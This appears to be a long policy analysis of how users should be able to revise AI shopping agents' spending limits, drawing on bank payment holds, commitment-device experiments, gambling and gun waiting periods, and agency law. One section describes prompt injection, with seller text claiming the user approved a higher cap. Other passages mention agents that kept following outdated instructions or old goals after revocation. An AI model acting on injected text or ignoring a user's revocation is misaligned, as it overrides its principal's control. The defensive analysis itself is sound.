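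The Financial Conduct Authority planned to collect data on delayed payments, including how many of them banks eventually completed, but its guidance contains no results. Apple describes its one-hour delay without reporting its effect on losses. The case for using delays to stop thieves therefore rests mostly on the mechanism, which is simple and plausible, but it is uncertain whether the mechanism also works against persuasion.

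### A counterpart who wants a quick concession

Suppose the household's agent has booked a van for €300 to move furniture, and on the morning of the move the driver demands another €80. The driver has good reason to ask if the user can raise the agent's spending limit with a tap. But a driver who knows that an increase would take until tomorrow gains nothing by asking and could lose the €300 job, so the household benefits in the same way as Schelling's buyer.

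But a driver who doesn't know about the delay, or doesn't believe in it, may leave, and then the household has no van. The delay works best if the agent mentions it when booking. It doesn't help if the driver asks for the €80 two days earlier or knows that the user has cash at home, or if the agent already has authority to pay €380.

Online sellers often rely on a deadline, as in the ten-minute offer that costs €80 more than the cap allows. This tactic may not work very well. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested sales tactics on large samples of American consumers and found that messages telling people to act now did not make them more likely to buy a dubious service. If countdowns were the only danger, this result would weaken the case for a delay. But pressure from a driver standing at the door with the sofa may be harder to resist than a countdown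 on a screen.

### A product that keeps asking

Dark patterns are designs that knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into a choice. In one of Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, people shown mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up for a service as those shown a neutral screen, and people shown aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction, which makes refusing more work than accepting, were especially effective. The aggressive patterns made people angry but the mild ones did not, so a company could use mild ones without driving many customers away.

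People may not be able to protect themselves by trying harder. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment in which Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and colleagues built dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site. The designs led people to give up private information even when their task was to protect it. Nagging, or asking again after a refusal, also worked on its own.

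Nagging works partly because consent can last for years, while a refusal lasts only a moment. If a user has a 2% chance of agreeing each time a product asks for a wider permission, the chance of having agreed is 22% after a year of monthly requests and 64% after 50 requests. OpenAI's list of choices for ChatGPT's approval card includes two lasting forms of consent, "Allow low-risk actions" and "Always allow", but the only refusal listed covers a single action. Claude Code's prompts put similar pressure on users, though some who loosened their permissions surely wanted the freedom from the start.

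An activation delay gives users less reason to give in to permission requests, though it doesn't stop the requests. If "Always allow" takes effect only tomorrow, only "Allow once" will help the user finish today's task. But a user who taps "Always allow" anyway will probably have forgotten by the next day, and the permission will widen without the user reconsidering it.

The effect of a waiting period depends on what happens when it ends. Singapore's banks release a held payment automatically unless the customer cancels it, while Apple requires a second check before a change goes through, so a forgotten request lapses. Apple's rule is better for permissions that a product requests, because the user has to want the change on two different days. The product should not repeatedly prompt the user for the second confirmation, and a lasting "no" option on the approval card would be a more direct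 remedy than any delay.

If the same product made users wait to narrow a permission, the delay would itself be an obstructive menu.

### Text that asks for wider permissions

An agent reads web pages, emails and messages from strangers, any of which can contain text meant to change what it does. A seller might write on its page that the user has agreed to a higher spending cap. Language models don't always distinguish such text from the user's own instructions, so an agent that can revise its own policies might act on it.

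Revisions should therefore come from the user through a separate channel, such as a settings screen that the agent can't operate. Banks use the same principle. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2024) describes "out-of-band" authentication, which relies on a separate communication channel, for example a physical token that has to be near the device making the payment. OpenAI includes changes to access and security settings among the actions that may need additional review.

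Text that misleads an agent can also affect how the agent describes a policy change, so asking the user to confirm the change in the same chat doesn't count as using a separate channel. The confirmation screen should take the old and new policies directly from the settings, so that the user sees "€200 to €5,000" rather than a summary such as "update delivery preferences".

### Why shared funds have waiting periods

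A change of rules can also hurt people who didn't ask for it. Suppose four neighbours keep €2,000 in a common account for bulk orders, and their agents may pay only one wholesaler from it. If any two neighbours can add a payee immediately, a fraudster who deceives two of them can take everyone's money. If everyone gets notice and the change takes effect after two days, the other two can object or withdraw their share.

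Systems that hold shared funds on a blockchain, a public record of transactions kept by many computers, often impose a waiting period on rule changes. They do this because transfers are hard to reverse and the people who can change the rules may control millions in other people's money. The wait gives members time to check that a change does what its supporters claim, and to leave if they dislike it.

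Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026 after an attacker suddenly took over its administrators' powers (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). According to Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, the attacker had misled legitimate administrators about what they were signing. The attacker stored their signatures with a tool that keeps a signed transaction valid for later, then submitted the transactions together. There was no bug in the exchange's software. Four Pillars blames the small number of signatures required and the lack of additional safeguards. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korean actors who exploited people's trust.

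A compulsory public wait before the new administrators took control would have given the people who had signed a chance to see what their signatures were about to do, and customers a chance to withdraw their money. The wait has to start when the change becomes public. The attacker had held the signatures for some time, so a wait counted from signing could have expired unnoticed.

Waiting periods also delay legitimate corrections. If the neighbours discover that the wholesaler's account belongs to a criminal, they can't wait two days to stop paying it. Any one of them should be able to freeze payments immediately, but unfreezing them or adding a payee should take the full two days.

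### Honest users who can't wait

Delays hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Singapore's banks advise customers to plan ahead for payments with a deadline, such as share purchases. University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that Apple's delay can prevent a university help desk from fixing a student's phone at the counter. The household might need medicine for a sick baby on a Saturday night, when the week's €200 is spent and the only open pharmacy isn't on the approved list.

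If users can tighten a policy at once but must wait to loosen it, they can stop the agent in an emergency. However, they can't loosen the policy quickly when they need the agent to buy medicine. An intruder could also remove every seller from the approved list and leave the household without groceries for a day. Letting users undo a recent tightening at once would fix this, but an intruder could then undo the user's attempt to lock the intruder out. Undoing a change should therefore require proof that an intruder is unlikely to have, such as a fingerprint.

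A narrow exception would allow the user to get the medicine. The product could let the user override the normal policies for one purchase of up to €100 each month. Singapore's bank hold exempts regular payments and recognised bills. Customers with other urgent payments can verify them at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. Pension members who have locked online withdrawals can still withdraw in person, according to CPF Board's *New default daily limit of $2,000 for online CPF withdrawals*.

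The system must be able to recognise an exception reliably. A Singaporean MP asked whether transfers to a customer's own account, which seem harmless, could be exempt from the hold. According to Fintech News Singapore, the regulator's chairman replied that a bank can't currently tell whether an account at another bank belongs to the same customer. An exception limited by amount avoids this problem. A fraudster may invent an emergency to use it, but can't take more than €100.

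An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose the household urgently needs to loosen a policy once every 20 months on average, and waiting costs it €20 each time. The delay then costs €12 a year. Suppose also that a thief has a 0.5% chance each year of getting in and trying to spend €2,000, and that a 12-hour delay stops 86% of such attempts, as in the table above for a user who takes 6 hours to notice. The delay then saves €8.60 a year, less than it costs. If the €100 exception covers nine out of ten emergencies, the cost falls to €1.20 a year. Even if every thief uses the exception, the delay still saves about €8.20.

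The third reply is to replace the wait with a second confirmation, on another device or by another person. Confirming on another device takes seconds and stops a thief who has only the phone, but a user who believes a fraudster will confirm twice. If a partner must confirm, the fraudster has to convince them too, but the partner may be asleep when the baby needs medicine, or may be the person misusing the account. Apple's exemption for familiar places also leaves users least protected against someone in the same home, which is a good reason to offer the stricter setting.

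For the household, delaying lasting increases by a day, with the €100 exception for emergencies, protects against thieves better than a second confirmation alone. It also gives a user who was talked into an increase at least a chance to reconsider. When a change loosens one rule and tightens another, the two parts can take effect at different times. If the user swaps one approved seller for another, the agent stops buying from the old one immediately and starts buying from the new one tomorrow. If the user raises the cap to €300 but wants to approve anything over €50, the approval rule starts today and the higher cap tomorrow.

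## Do people choose better when they must wait or have bound themselves?

A household might want a delay before its agent's spending cap can be raised, even if nobody ever tried to cheat the household. Late on a Saturday night, the user may raise the cap to buy something they will regret by Monday. But they may also raise it to replace a car seat the baby has outgrown, and then the delay only gets in the way. A delay is worth having only if it prevents more harm from regretted purchases than it causes by holding up sensible ones.

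### Temptation and changing needs

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who must divide a sum of money between spending now and saving for later. The person expects that, when the time comes, they will learn how much they need to spend now, which nobody else can check, and will also be tempted to spend more than they would have wanted in advance.

The model treats the person as two selves. The earlier self wants to maximise the average of θU(c) + W(k), where c is spending now, k is what remains for later, U and W measure what each is worth to the person, and θ is how great the need turns out to be. The later self, who does the spending, maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is at most 1. A smaller β means the later self cares less about the future and is more tempted to spend now.

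If β were 1, the two selves would agree and the person should keep every option open. The person could fix the right amount in advance if θ never varied. For people who face both temptation and changing needs, Amador and colleagues show that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, which amounts to a cap on spending. If the distribution of needs meets a condition that many common distributions satisfy, the cap is enough by itself, and the person should be free to spend any amount below it.

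This is because the later self sometimes wants to spend more than the earlier self would approve of even in the greatest possible need. Forbidding those amounts costs nothing. The best cap is somewhat lower still, and satisfies

E[θ | θ ≥ θ*] · U′(c*) = W′(k*),

where c* is the cap, k* is what it leaves for later, and θ* is the need at which the cap starts to bind. U′ and W′ are the value of one more euro now and later. In words, the cap should be the right amount for the average need in the weeks when it binds.

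A simplified example with invented figures shows how this might work for the household. Suppose it needs to spend between €100 and €220 a week, with every amount equally likely, temptation adds €20, and the harm grows with the square of the gap between what it spends and what it needs. The best cap is €200. It limits spending in the third of weeks when the household needs more than €180, and the average need in those weeks is €200.

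The table shows what happens as temptation grows. The typical miss is the root-mean-square gap between what the household spends and what it needs.

| Weekly temptation | Best cap | Weeks in which it binds | Typical miss with no cap | Typical miss spending exactly €160 every week | Typical miss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €200 | 33% | €20 | €35 | €18 |
| €40 | €180 | 67% | €40 | €35 | €30 |
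| €60 | €160 | 100% | €60 | €35 | €35 |

When temptation is mild, the cap hardly helps, and a rigid budget is much worse than no limit at all. When temptation reaches €60, the cap binds every week, so flexibility has no value. A cap helps a household most between these extremes, when temptation and changes in need are both substantial.

These gains depend on the tempted user being unable to lift the cap. If the user can lift it with one tap, the household is no better off than with no cap. A rule that lets users lower a cap at once but makes them wait to raise it fits the model well, because the model's later self is tempted only to spend more.

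Amador and colleagues also point out that the conflict disappears if an outsider can verify the need, because the person can then write an exception for it into the arrangement. For example, the household could exempt pharmacy purchases, since the agent can check which shop it is buying from. The agent can't check whether the user needs a new coat.

*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two of the original paper's results and shows that the best arrangement can include "money burning" (a penalty that benefits nobody), even for someone in the greatest need. So a cap that users can exceed for a fee may sometimes work better than one they can't exceed at all.

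### What a day's wait changes

A wait can work against a temptation that returns every evening as well as against a passing mood, but in different ways.

Suppose a purchase would give the user €100 worth of pleasure tonight and cost €120 worth of other things next month. With a β of 0.7, the user counts the later cost as only €84 and buys. If a higher cap would take effect only tomorrow, the user has to decide in advance. The pleasure is then in the future too, so the user counts it as €70, which is less than €84, and doesn't ask for the increase.

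Asking for a second confirmation the next day adds little against this kind of temptation. Once the purchase is available again, the user again compares €100 with €84 and confirms. A second confirmation is more useful when the user asked for the increase while angry, drunk or excited and has since calmed down.

### Gambling limits in Britain

The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* sets out the rules in force since 30 September 2026 for British gambling companies. They must let customers lower a limit immediately unless a technical failure prevents it. To raise a limit, a customer must ask, wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request. An earlier version, in force from October 2025, has the same wording on this point.

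The newer rules mainly change what counts towards a limit. Companies must now offer a "gross" deposit limit, which counts all the money a customer pays in and ignores withdrawals. A net limit subtracts withdrawals, so a customer with a £50 net limit who deposits £50, then wins and withdraws £50, can deposit another £50. An agent's spending cap raises the same question about refunds. A household that returns a €60 pair of shoes may or may not expect to be able to spend that €60 again that week.

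Customers enter the amount in an empty box, so they can't mistake a suggested figure for advice. The company must prompt active customers to review their account at least every six months. At least once a year, it must ask those without a limit whether they want one.

The 24-hour wait could plausibly reduce losses, but evidence that it does is hard to find. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (2019), Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring randomly prompted some of about 4,300 online slot players to set a deposit limit. The prompts did not affect how much the players lost. The trial varied the prompt rather than the wait, so it is weak evidence about the wait, but it suggests that inviting people to choose any limit they like may not achieve much.

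Customers who don't want to wait can also get round a limit by opening an account with another company, since the rules don't require limits to apply across companies.

### Waiting for a handgun

The best evidence that a short wait can prevent serious harm comes from American gun laws. Many states have at some time made handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before receiving the gun. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examines every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. It compares changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with those in other states, and estimates that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%.

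States choose their own laws, so those that adopt a waiting period may also be doing other things to reduce violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998. They again estimated a 17% drop in gun homicides. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so people don't seem to have switched to other weapons. The federal law also required background checks, so the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically.

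Their results on suicide were less firm. Most versions of the analysis showed gun suicides falling by between 6% and 11%, but the finding did not hold when they allowed each state its own long-run trend. Later work supports an effect, though its size varies. Hadah estimates a 12% fall in gun suicides, with no sign of a switch to other methods. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* describes a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley that found a fall of about 5%. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence moderate for both firearm suicides and total homicides.

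Arnold and Priestley also found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. A wait seems to work less well when there is a quick alternative nearby. Most users of a shopping agent have such an alternative, because they can pay with their own card.

The size of these effects doesn't carry over to spending caps, since few purchases involve such intense feelings or terrible consequences. But the finding that some dangerous impulses pass within a few days may carry over. A wait is therefore most likely to help before the agent does something the user can't reverse, such as booking a non-refundable holiday.

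### Waiting beforehand and undoing afterwards

Many consumer laws let people act at once and change their minds later. In the European Union, shoppers can return most things they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. In the United States, federal rules give people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers.

Few people seem to use cooling-off rights. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer a cooling-off period, and most reported that few or none of their customers ever cancelled. Perhaps the customers were happy with their purchases. Some sellers may also have behaved better because they knew customers could cancel. But customers who regretted a purchase may have put off cancelling it, just as workers put off changing their pension contributions.

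If the user does nothing, a wait that ends with a second confirmation leaves the cap at €200, whereas a right to undo leaves the higher cap in force. The advantage of the right to undo is that it doesn't delay anyone who had a good reason to raise the cap, so the nappies arrive today.

Undoing a revision doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. If the user raises the spending cap to €500 on Saturday and lowers it on Monday, the agent may have spent the €500 on Sunday. A right to undo protects users only if they can also reverse the purchases.

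A product could combine the two by letting an increase take effect at once but lapse after 24 hours unless the user confirms it. Urgent purchases could then go ahead, and an increase the user had forgotten about would expire. This wouldn't prevent Saturday night's purchase, but it would keep a decision made on one bad evening from loosening the policy for months.

### Savings that people couldn't withdraw early

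Some people bind themselves even when no law requires it. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to test a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or amount they had chosen and couldn't later change. The account paid no extra interest, so its only advantage over an ordinary account was the restriction.

The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28%) opened one. A year later, the savings of clients who received the offer had grown by 411 pesos more than those of a control group. This was only about $8, but it was 81% of their original average balance.

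The effect of offering the new account on average savings is uncertain. Another group received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and the difference in average savings between that group and clients offered the new account could easily be due to chance. However, clients offered the account were 6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings by over a fifth than clients who only received encouragement.

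The account restricted withdrawals, but clients could deposit any amount at any time. They could also withdraw early for needs that an outsider could verify, by showing a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate, or official proof of moving away. Nobody had used these exceptions after six months, so they hadn't weakened the commitment, though a longer period might have included more emergencies.

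### Smokers who bet against themselves

The same bank later offered smokers a much harsher contract, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested. A smoker deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity.

Only 11% of smokers accepted the offer, and they put in an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. Smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the difference persisted in surprise tests six months after the contract had ended. The surprise tests are more convincing, because a smoker could pass the first test by stopping for a few days. Few smokers in the control group quit, so the offer increased quitting by more than a third.

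But 66% of those who signed the contract failed. Some may have smoked less for a while, or made it easier to quit later by trying. Even so, most of the people who took the contract lost money and didn't get what they had wanted from it. (Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board, as they disclosed.)

### Phone limits that changed the next day

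The closest evidence to an agent's settings comes from a smartphone experiment. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit immediately.

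Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on social media, browsers and YouTube than people who could not. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. The effect declined only slightly over time. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for another three weeks.

These users faced an activation delay of less than a day when they loosened a policy. They paid no penalty and could change the limit every day. Far more people accepted this arrangement than the savings account or the smoking contract. The experiments differed in many other ways, but it seems reasonable that more people will accept a limit when they know they can change it tomorrow.

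The surveys also asked participants for their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits that matched it. Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this guidance. They also warn that the participants were volunteers and that the study took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The experiment compared having limits with having none, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the overnight wait.

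It is also unclear how much better off the limits made people. Those who could set them reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep over their phones, but the small improvement in overall well-being could have been due to chance. The benefits were also uneven. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, estimates that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A compulsory limit would therefore burden many people who had little to gain from it.

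Another part of the experiment suggests that a temporary limit can still have an effect after it ends. When the researchers paid people for three weeks to use the apps less, use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. A household that kept a strict takeaway budget for a month might find it easier to spend less afterwards, though nobody has tested this with shopping agents.

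### Commitments that people chose and then broke

People who know they lack self-control may still choose the wrong remedy. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a savings account in the Philippines that required regular deposits. Clients chose in advance how large a penalty they would pay to charity if they stopped. Twenty-seven percent of those offered the account took it.

The account raised savings by an average of 585 pesos relative to the control group, about four times the increase from an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of clients broke the contract and paid the penalty, about a day's wage. Almost everyone either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the whole plan. John argues that this pattern doesn't look like bad luck, because bad luck would have interrupted savers at all stages.

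John thinks many clients knew they lacked self-control but underestimated how much, so they chose a penalty too small to change their behaviour and then had to pay it. Consistent with this, 80% had chosen the smallest penalty allowed, and people who seemed most aware of their weakness were less likely to sign up, but also less likely to break the contract if they did. Some clients may instead have been too optimistic about their income or had disagreements at home.

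Of the people who opened the account that only restricted withdrawals, 79% never made another deposit. Those who had promised to reach a certain amount couldn't withdraw their first deposit until they reached it, so their money could stay there indefinitely or be lost to fees. A commitment with no end date and no exit can bind people long after they have given up on its purpose.

Choosing to be bound may not show that people know what they need. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera and colleagues offered gym members contracts that would penalise them if they didn't exercise enough. Many accepted, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also accepted a contract that would penalise them for going to the gym too often. It is hard to see why the same person would need both, so some may have been confused, or may have agreed because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

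Allcott and colleagues argue that this criticism applies less to their phone limits. Their participants kept using the limits for 12 weeks rather than accepting an unfamiliar contract once, and those who used them more also showed other signs of wanting to control their phone use. This is a good reply, and it suggests a test for commitments in an agent's settings. If users keep a commitment after experiencing it, that is much better evidence that they want it than a box ticked during set-up.

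### Investors who can change their bets less often

In the examples so far, people were tempted to loosen a limit. Investors may instead be tempted to pull out after a loss. In *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (1997), Gneezy and Potters let students bet on a lottery for nine rounds. In each round, students had a one-in-three chance of winning two and a half times their stake and otherwise lost it, so a €1 bet earned about 17 cents on average.

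In one experiment, students who chose a bet and saw the result every round bet about half of their money on average. Students who had to choose one bet for three rounds at a time, and saw only the combined result, bet about two-thirds. The usual explanation is that people hate losses and judge each result separately. A single round loses money about 67% of the time, but three rounds together do so only about 30% of the time.

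Because the second group had both less feedback and less freedom to revise, the experiment couldn't separate their effects. Later studies that tried to do so disagreed. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2005) found that reducing feedback was enough to make people bet more, while Langer and Weber (2008) found that the length of the commitment mattered much more than feedback. Fellner and Sutter (2009), in *Causes, Consequences, and Cures of Myopic Loss Aversion*, found that the freedom to revise was at least as important as feedback.

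When Fellner and Sutter let people choose between a long and a short binding period, the participants had no clear preference. Most kept the default, and those who switched were more likely to choose the shorter period. So people might not ask for a limit on revision even when it would raise their average earnings.

These results are relevant to agents that manage investments, but they don't show that every user should lock their agent's investment policy. A larger bet earns more on average but is riskier, so a cautious person may prefer a smaller one. The lottery's odds also never changed, so players had nothing to learn by watching it, whereas a user whose agent holds shares in a failing company does have something to learn by watching them.

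They also show that it isn't always right to let users tighten a policy at once but make them wait to loosen it. If the danger is that the user sells everything after one bad week, the hasty revision is a tightening. Delaying it would be risky, because the user might have a good reason to stop the agent. Showing results once a month instead of every hour might prevent some hasty revisions without taking away any control.

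### Should the earlier or the later self decide?

Amador and colleagues judge every arrangement by the wishes of the earlier self. They point out that the same mathematics applies to a parent who wants a child to study more than the child wants to. We can therefore use the model to find the best limit for whoever sets it, but not to show that this person should be in charge.

There is a good case for favoring the user's earlier decision. A user who sets a €200 spending cap on a quiet Sunday can think about the whole year, and would probably agree with the cap on most other days. The user disagrees only when tempted to spend more.

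But the later self often knows more. A user who raises the spending cap to buy concert tickets may have given in to temptation, or may have just learned that a favourite singer is about to retire, and the agent's records look the same in both cases. The earlier self can also be swayed by a mood, for example after opening an alarming credit card bill. Values change too, so a user who planned to save every spare euro may come to care more about seeing friends.

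It helps to ask people again after the temptation has passed. The phone users had lived with their limits for weeks before they gave up money to keep them, so they were not merely following an old plan. John offered clients a second round of the savings account and concluded from their answers that many had chosen the account by mistake the first time. An agent could ask a week later whether the user was glad the cap held.

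The conflict is most serious in mental health care. Some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives, which ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law provides for such directives. In a British survey by Gergel and colleagues (2021), 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported the idea, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents had chosen to take part, and the survey measured opinions rather than the results of treatment.

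Some evidence comes from a milder arrangement, the advance statement, in which patients record how they want to be treated in a crisis. In 2016, de Jong and colleagues combined randomised trials of these statements and found that patients who had one were about 23% less likely to be hospitalised against their will. But the statements generally weren't binding, so the benefit may have come from better planning and communication.

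The argument for self-binding directives applies only when illness has impaired the person's ability to decide. Someone who wants to buy concert tickets can still decide, even if they will regret the purchase, so the directives do not justify an agent that refuses its user indefinitely. At most, they support letting people state in advance when their later wishes deserve less trust. For example, a user could ask for a delay on any increase requested after midnight and still be able to remove that rule in the daytime.

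### Commitments that an agent enforces

Many of the savers in the Philippines failed because they had to keep making deposits. An agent's cap avoids this common reason for failure because the agent applies it to every order without any effort from the user. But a bad commitment can also continue unnoticed, so a delay the user chose in January should lapse after a few months unless they renew it. If the delay lapses by mistake, the household loses some protection against temptation but can still buy what it needs.

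Even when users can pay with their own card instead, the extra step may stop some purchases, especially those they would have approved with one tap. The phone limits reduced use even though participants presumably had other screens.

An agent can create temptation as well as restrain it. One that searches for bargains all day may offer its user more chances to overspend than they would have found alone. It could hold back offers that aren't urgent and show them together the next morning, which would give the user time to think without delaying any revision to its standing policies.

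The agent shouldn't suggest how strict the commitment should be, because users may mistake its suggestion for their own idea, as many of the analysts who worked with Claude Code did. It would be safer to first ask users how much they would ideally like to spend, as researchers did for screen time in the phone surveys, and then offer a limit at that amount. Users who are happy with their spending could decline and avoid an unnecessary one-day wait to raise their cap.

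## When can a user withdraw an agent's authority, and who bears the cost of delay?

A user who fears temptation might promise never to dismiss the agent that enforces their spending cap, but under the law on human agents, they could generally dismiss it anyway.

### Dismissing a human agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises the American rules, and courts often follow it, though it isn't legislation. A principal can revoke an agent's authority whatever the two have agreed, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. A principal who had promised to keep the agent for a year may owe compensation, but the agent still loses the authority to act.

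The exceptions are narrow. A principal generally can't revoke a power given as security, which protects the interests of its holder or someone else. For example, a lender might lend the household €1,000 in return for the power to sell its cargo bike if it doesn't repay. The household can't cancel that power the day before the sale, but the power ends once the household repays the loan. Shareholders can also give someone an irrevocable right to vote their shares, if legislation allows it.

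An ordinary shopping agent fits neither exception, so a supermarket that wants a household's business for three months can't count on the household's agent keeping its authority that long. It would do better to make a contract with the household itself, under which the household could still leave at any time but would have to repay the discount if it left early.

A human agent's authority can also end without anyone revoking it, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree to the action. An assistant told to buy size 3 nappies should stop buying them on learning that the baby now wears size 4. The coding agents that followed outdated instruction files in nine choices out of ten did not meet this standard.

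### An order placed five minutes after the change

Suppose the user removes the hardware shop from the approved list at noon. The shop accepted the agent's order for a €40 lamp at 11:59. At 12:05 it accepts another, for €60 of paint, because nobody has told it about the change.

If the agent were human, the household would have to honour the order for the lamp, because the agent had authority when it placed the order. The household may be able to return the lamp under consumer law, but not on the ground that it later changed its mind about the shop.

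The result for the paint depends on who knew about the revocation at 12:05.

| Who knew | Must the household honour the order? | Can it claim against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the agent nor the shop | Yes, because the agent still had authority | No |
| The agent but not the shop | Probably, because of apparent authority | Probably, because the agent exceeded its authority |
| Both | No | It has no purchase to pay for |

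Apparent authority is an agent's power to bind the principal when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. It can outlast the agent's actual authority, and ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably hold that belief. The principal therefore bears the cost of slow notice, having known about the change and been able to tell the outsider.

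Apparent agency does not protect every seller. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, explains that apparent agency can't arise solely from what the supposed agent does. A shop that had never dealt with the user couldn't rely on the agent's assurance that it was allowed to buy paint. A shop would have a better case if the user had opened an account there and had paid for the agent's orders for months.

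### When the agent is software

Courts may not apply these rules directly to AI agents, because the Restatement defines an agent as a person and a program isn't legally a person. A court could instead treat the program as a tool and its orders as the household's own, as if the user had placed them.

The household would probably have to pay for the paint in either case. Under a separate rule in the Restatement, people can be liable if they carelessly let others believe a transaction is theirs. That rule might apply to a user who removes the shop from the agent's settings but leaves in place the shop's stored permission to charge the account.

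The bigger difference is in what the household can recover. It can't sue a program for exceeding its authority, so it would need a claim against the company that made the program. Whether it has such a claim may depend on terms the company wrote.

It is also unclear when software has notice of a revocation. A human assistant has notice on reading the message. With an AI agent, the relevant moment could be when the user taps "save", when the maker's server stores the change, or when the running session loads it. These moments can be far apart, as with the models that kept pursuing their old goal after researchers had rewritten their instructions. It would be fairest to count from when the server receives the change, because the user has then done everything they can and the maker controls the rest.

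Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, repeats a press report that someone testing the personal assistant Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. Vogel, who runs an organisation that promotes responsible AI, thinks people have yet to settle what authorisation means when software acts. She notes that under California law companies can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But this doesn't determine whether the maker, the shop or the payment company should bear a particular loss.

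### Stopping a standing payment

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because customers authorise regular payments and later change their minds. Under the American rules in eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*, customers can stop such a payment by telling their bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before it is due. If they do so orally, the bank may ask them to confirm the request in writing within 14 days, and the request lapses if they don't.

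Customers can also withdraw the whole authorisation. Once they tell the bank, it must block all future payments under that authorisation without waiting for the company collecting the money to stop requesting payments, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, the official interpretation of the rules. The bank may again require written proof within 14 days. The household would benefit from the same arrangement with its agent's payment service, because a user who removed the hardware shop would be protected even if the shop ignored the message.

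Customers in the European Union have a later deadline. The payment services directive (EUR-Lex, 2025) lets them revoke a direct debit until the end of the business day before the money is due to leave the account, so the deadline for a Friday payment is the end of Thursday. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) set the same deadline in the United Kingdom.

Missing the deadline also matters less in the EU. For eight weeks after a euro direct debit, the customer can normally get the money back from the bank without giving a reason. For other payments that a seller collects, the customer can claim a refund if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the seller took more than the customer could reasonably have expected. A refund doesn't necessarily cancel the debt, so a household that kept the nappies would still owe the seller for them.

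Direct debits suit a nappy subscription, but most shopping agents will probably pay by card or through a service that starts a bank transfer. Under the directive, customers generally can't revoke a single payment of this kind after consenting to it. They can withdraw consent to a series of payments, and later payments in the series then count as unauthorised. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it.

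If the household had withdrawn its consent with the bank at noon, it might get back the €60 for the paint but still owe the shop €60 under agency rules. But changing a setting in the agent's app doesn't necessarily withdraw consent with the bank. An app that lets users remove a seller should pass the change on to the payment service, or tell the user that it hasn't.

The EU is replacing these rules. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the new package on 29 October 2026. The regulation in that package will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*.

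### What a digital mandate needs

A shop that checks only the signature on a digital mandate will still accept the mandate after the user has changed their mind, so the user needs another way to revoke it.

An expiry date limits how long a mandate stays usable after the user revokes it. Suppose the household's mandate runs for a week and shops can't check whether it has been revoked. If the user revokes it at a random moment, it will stay usable for another three and a half days on average. If it ran for only an hour, the average would be half an hour. The user wouldn't have to sign a new mandate every hour, because the payment service could issue each one automatically until the user revoked the policy.

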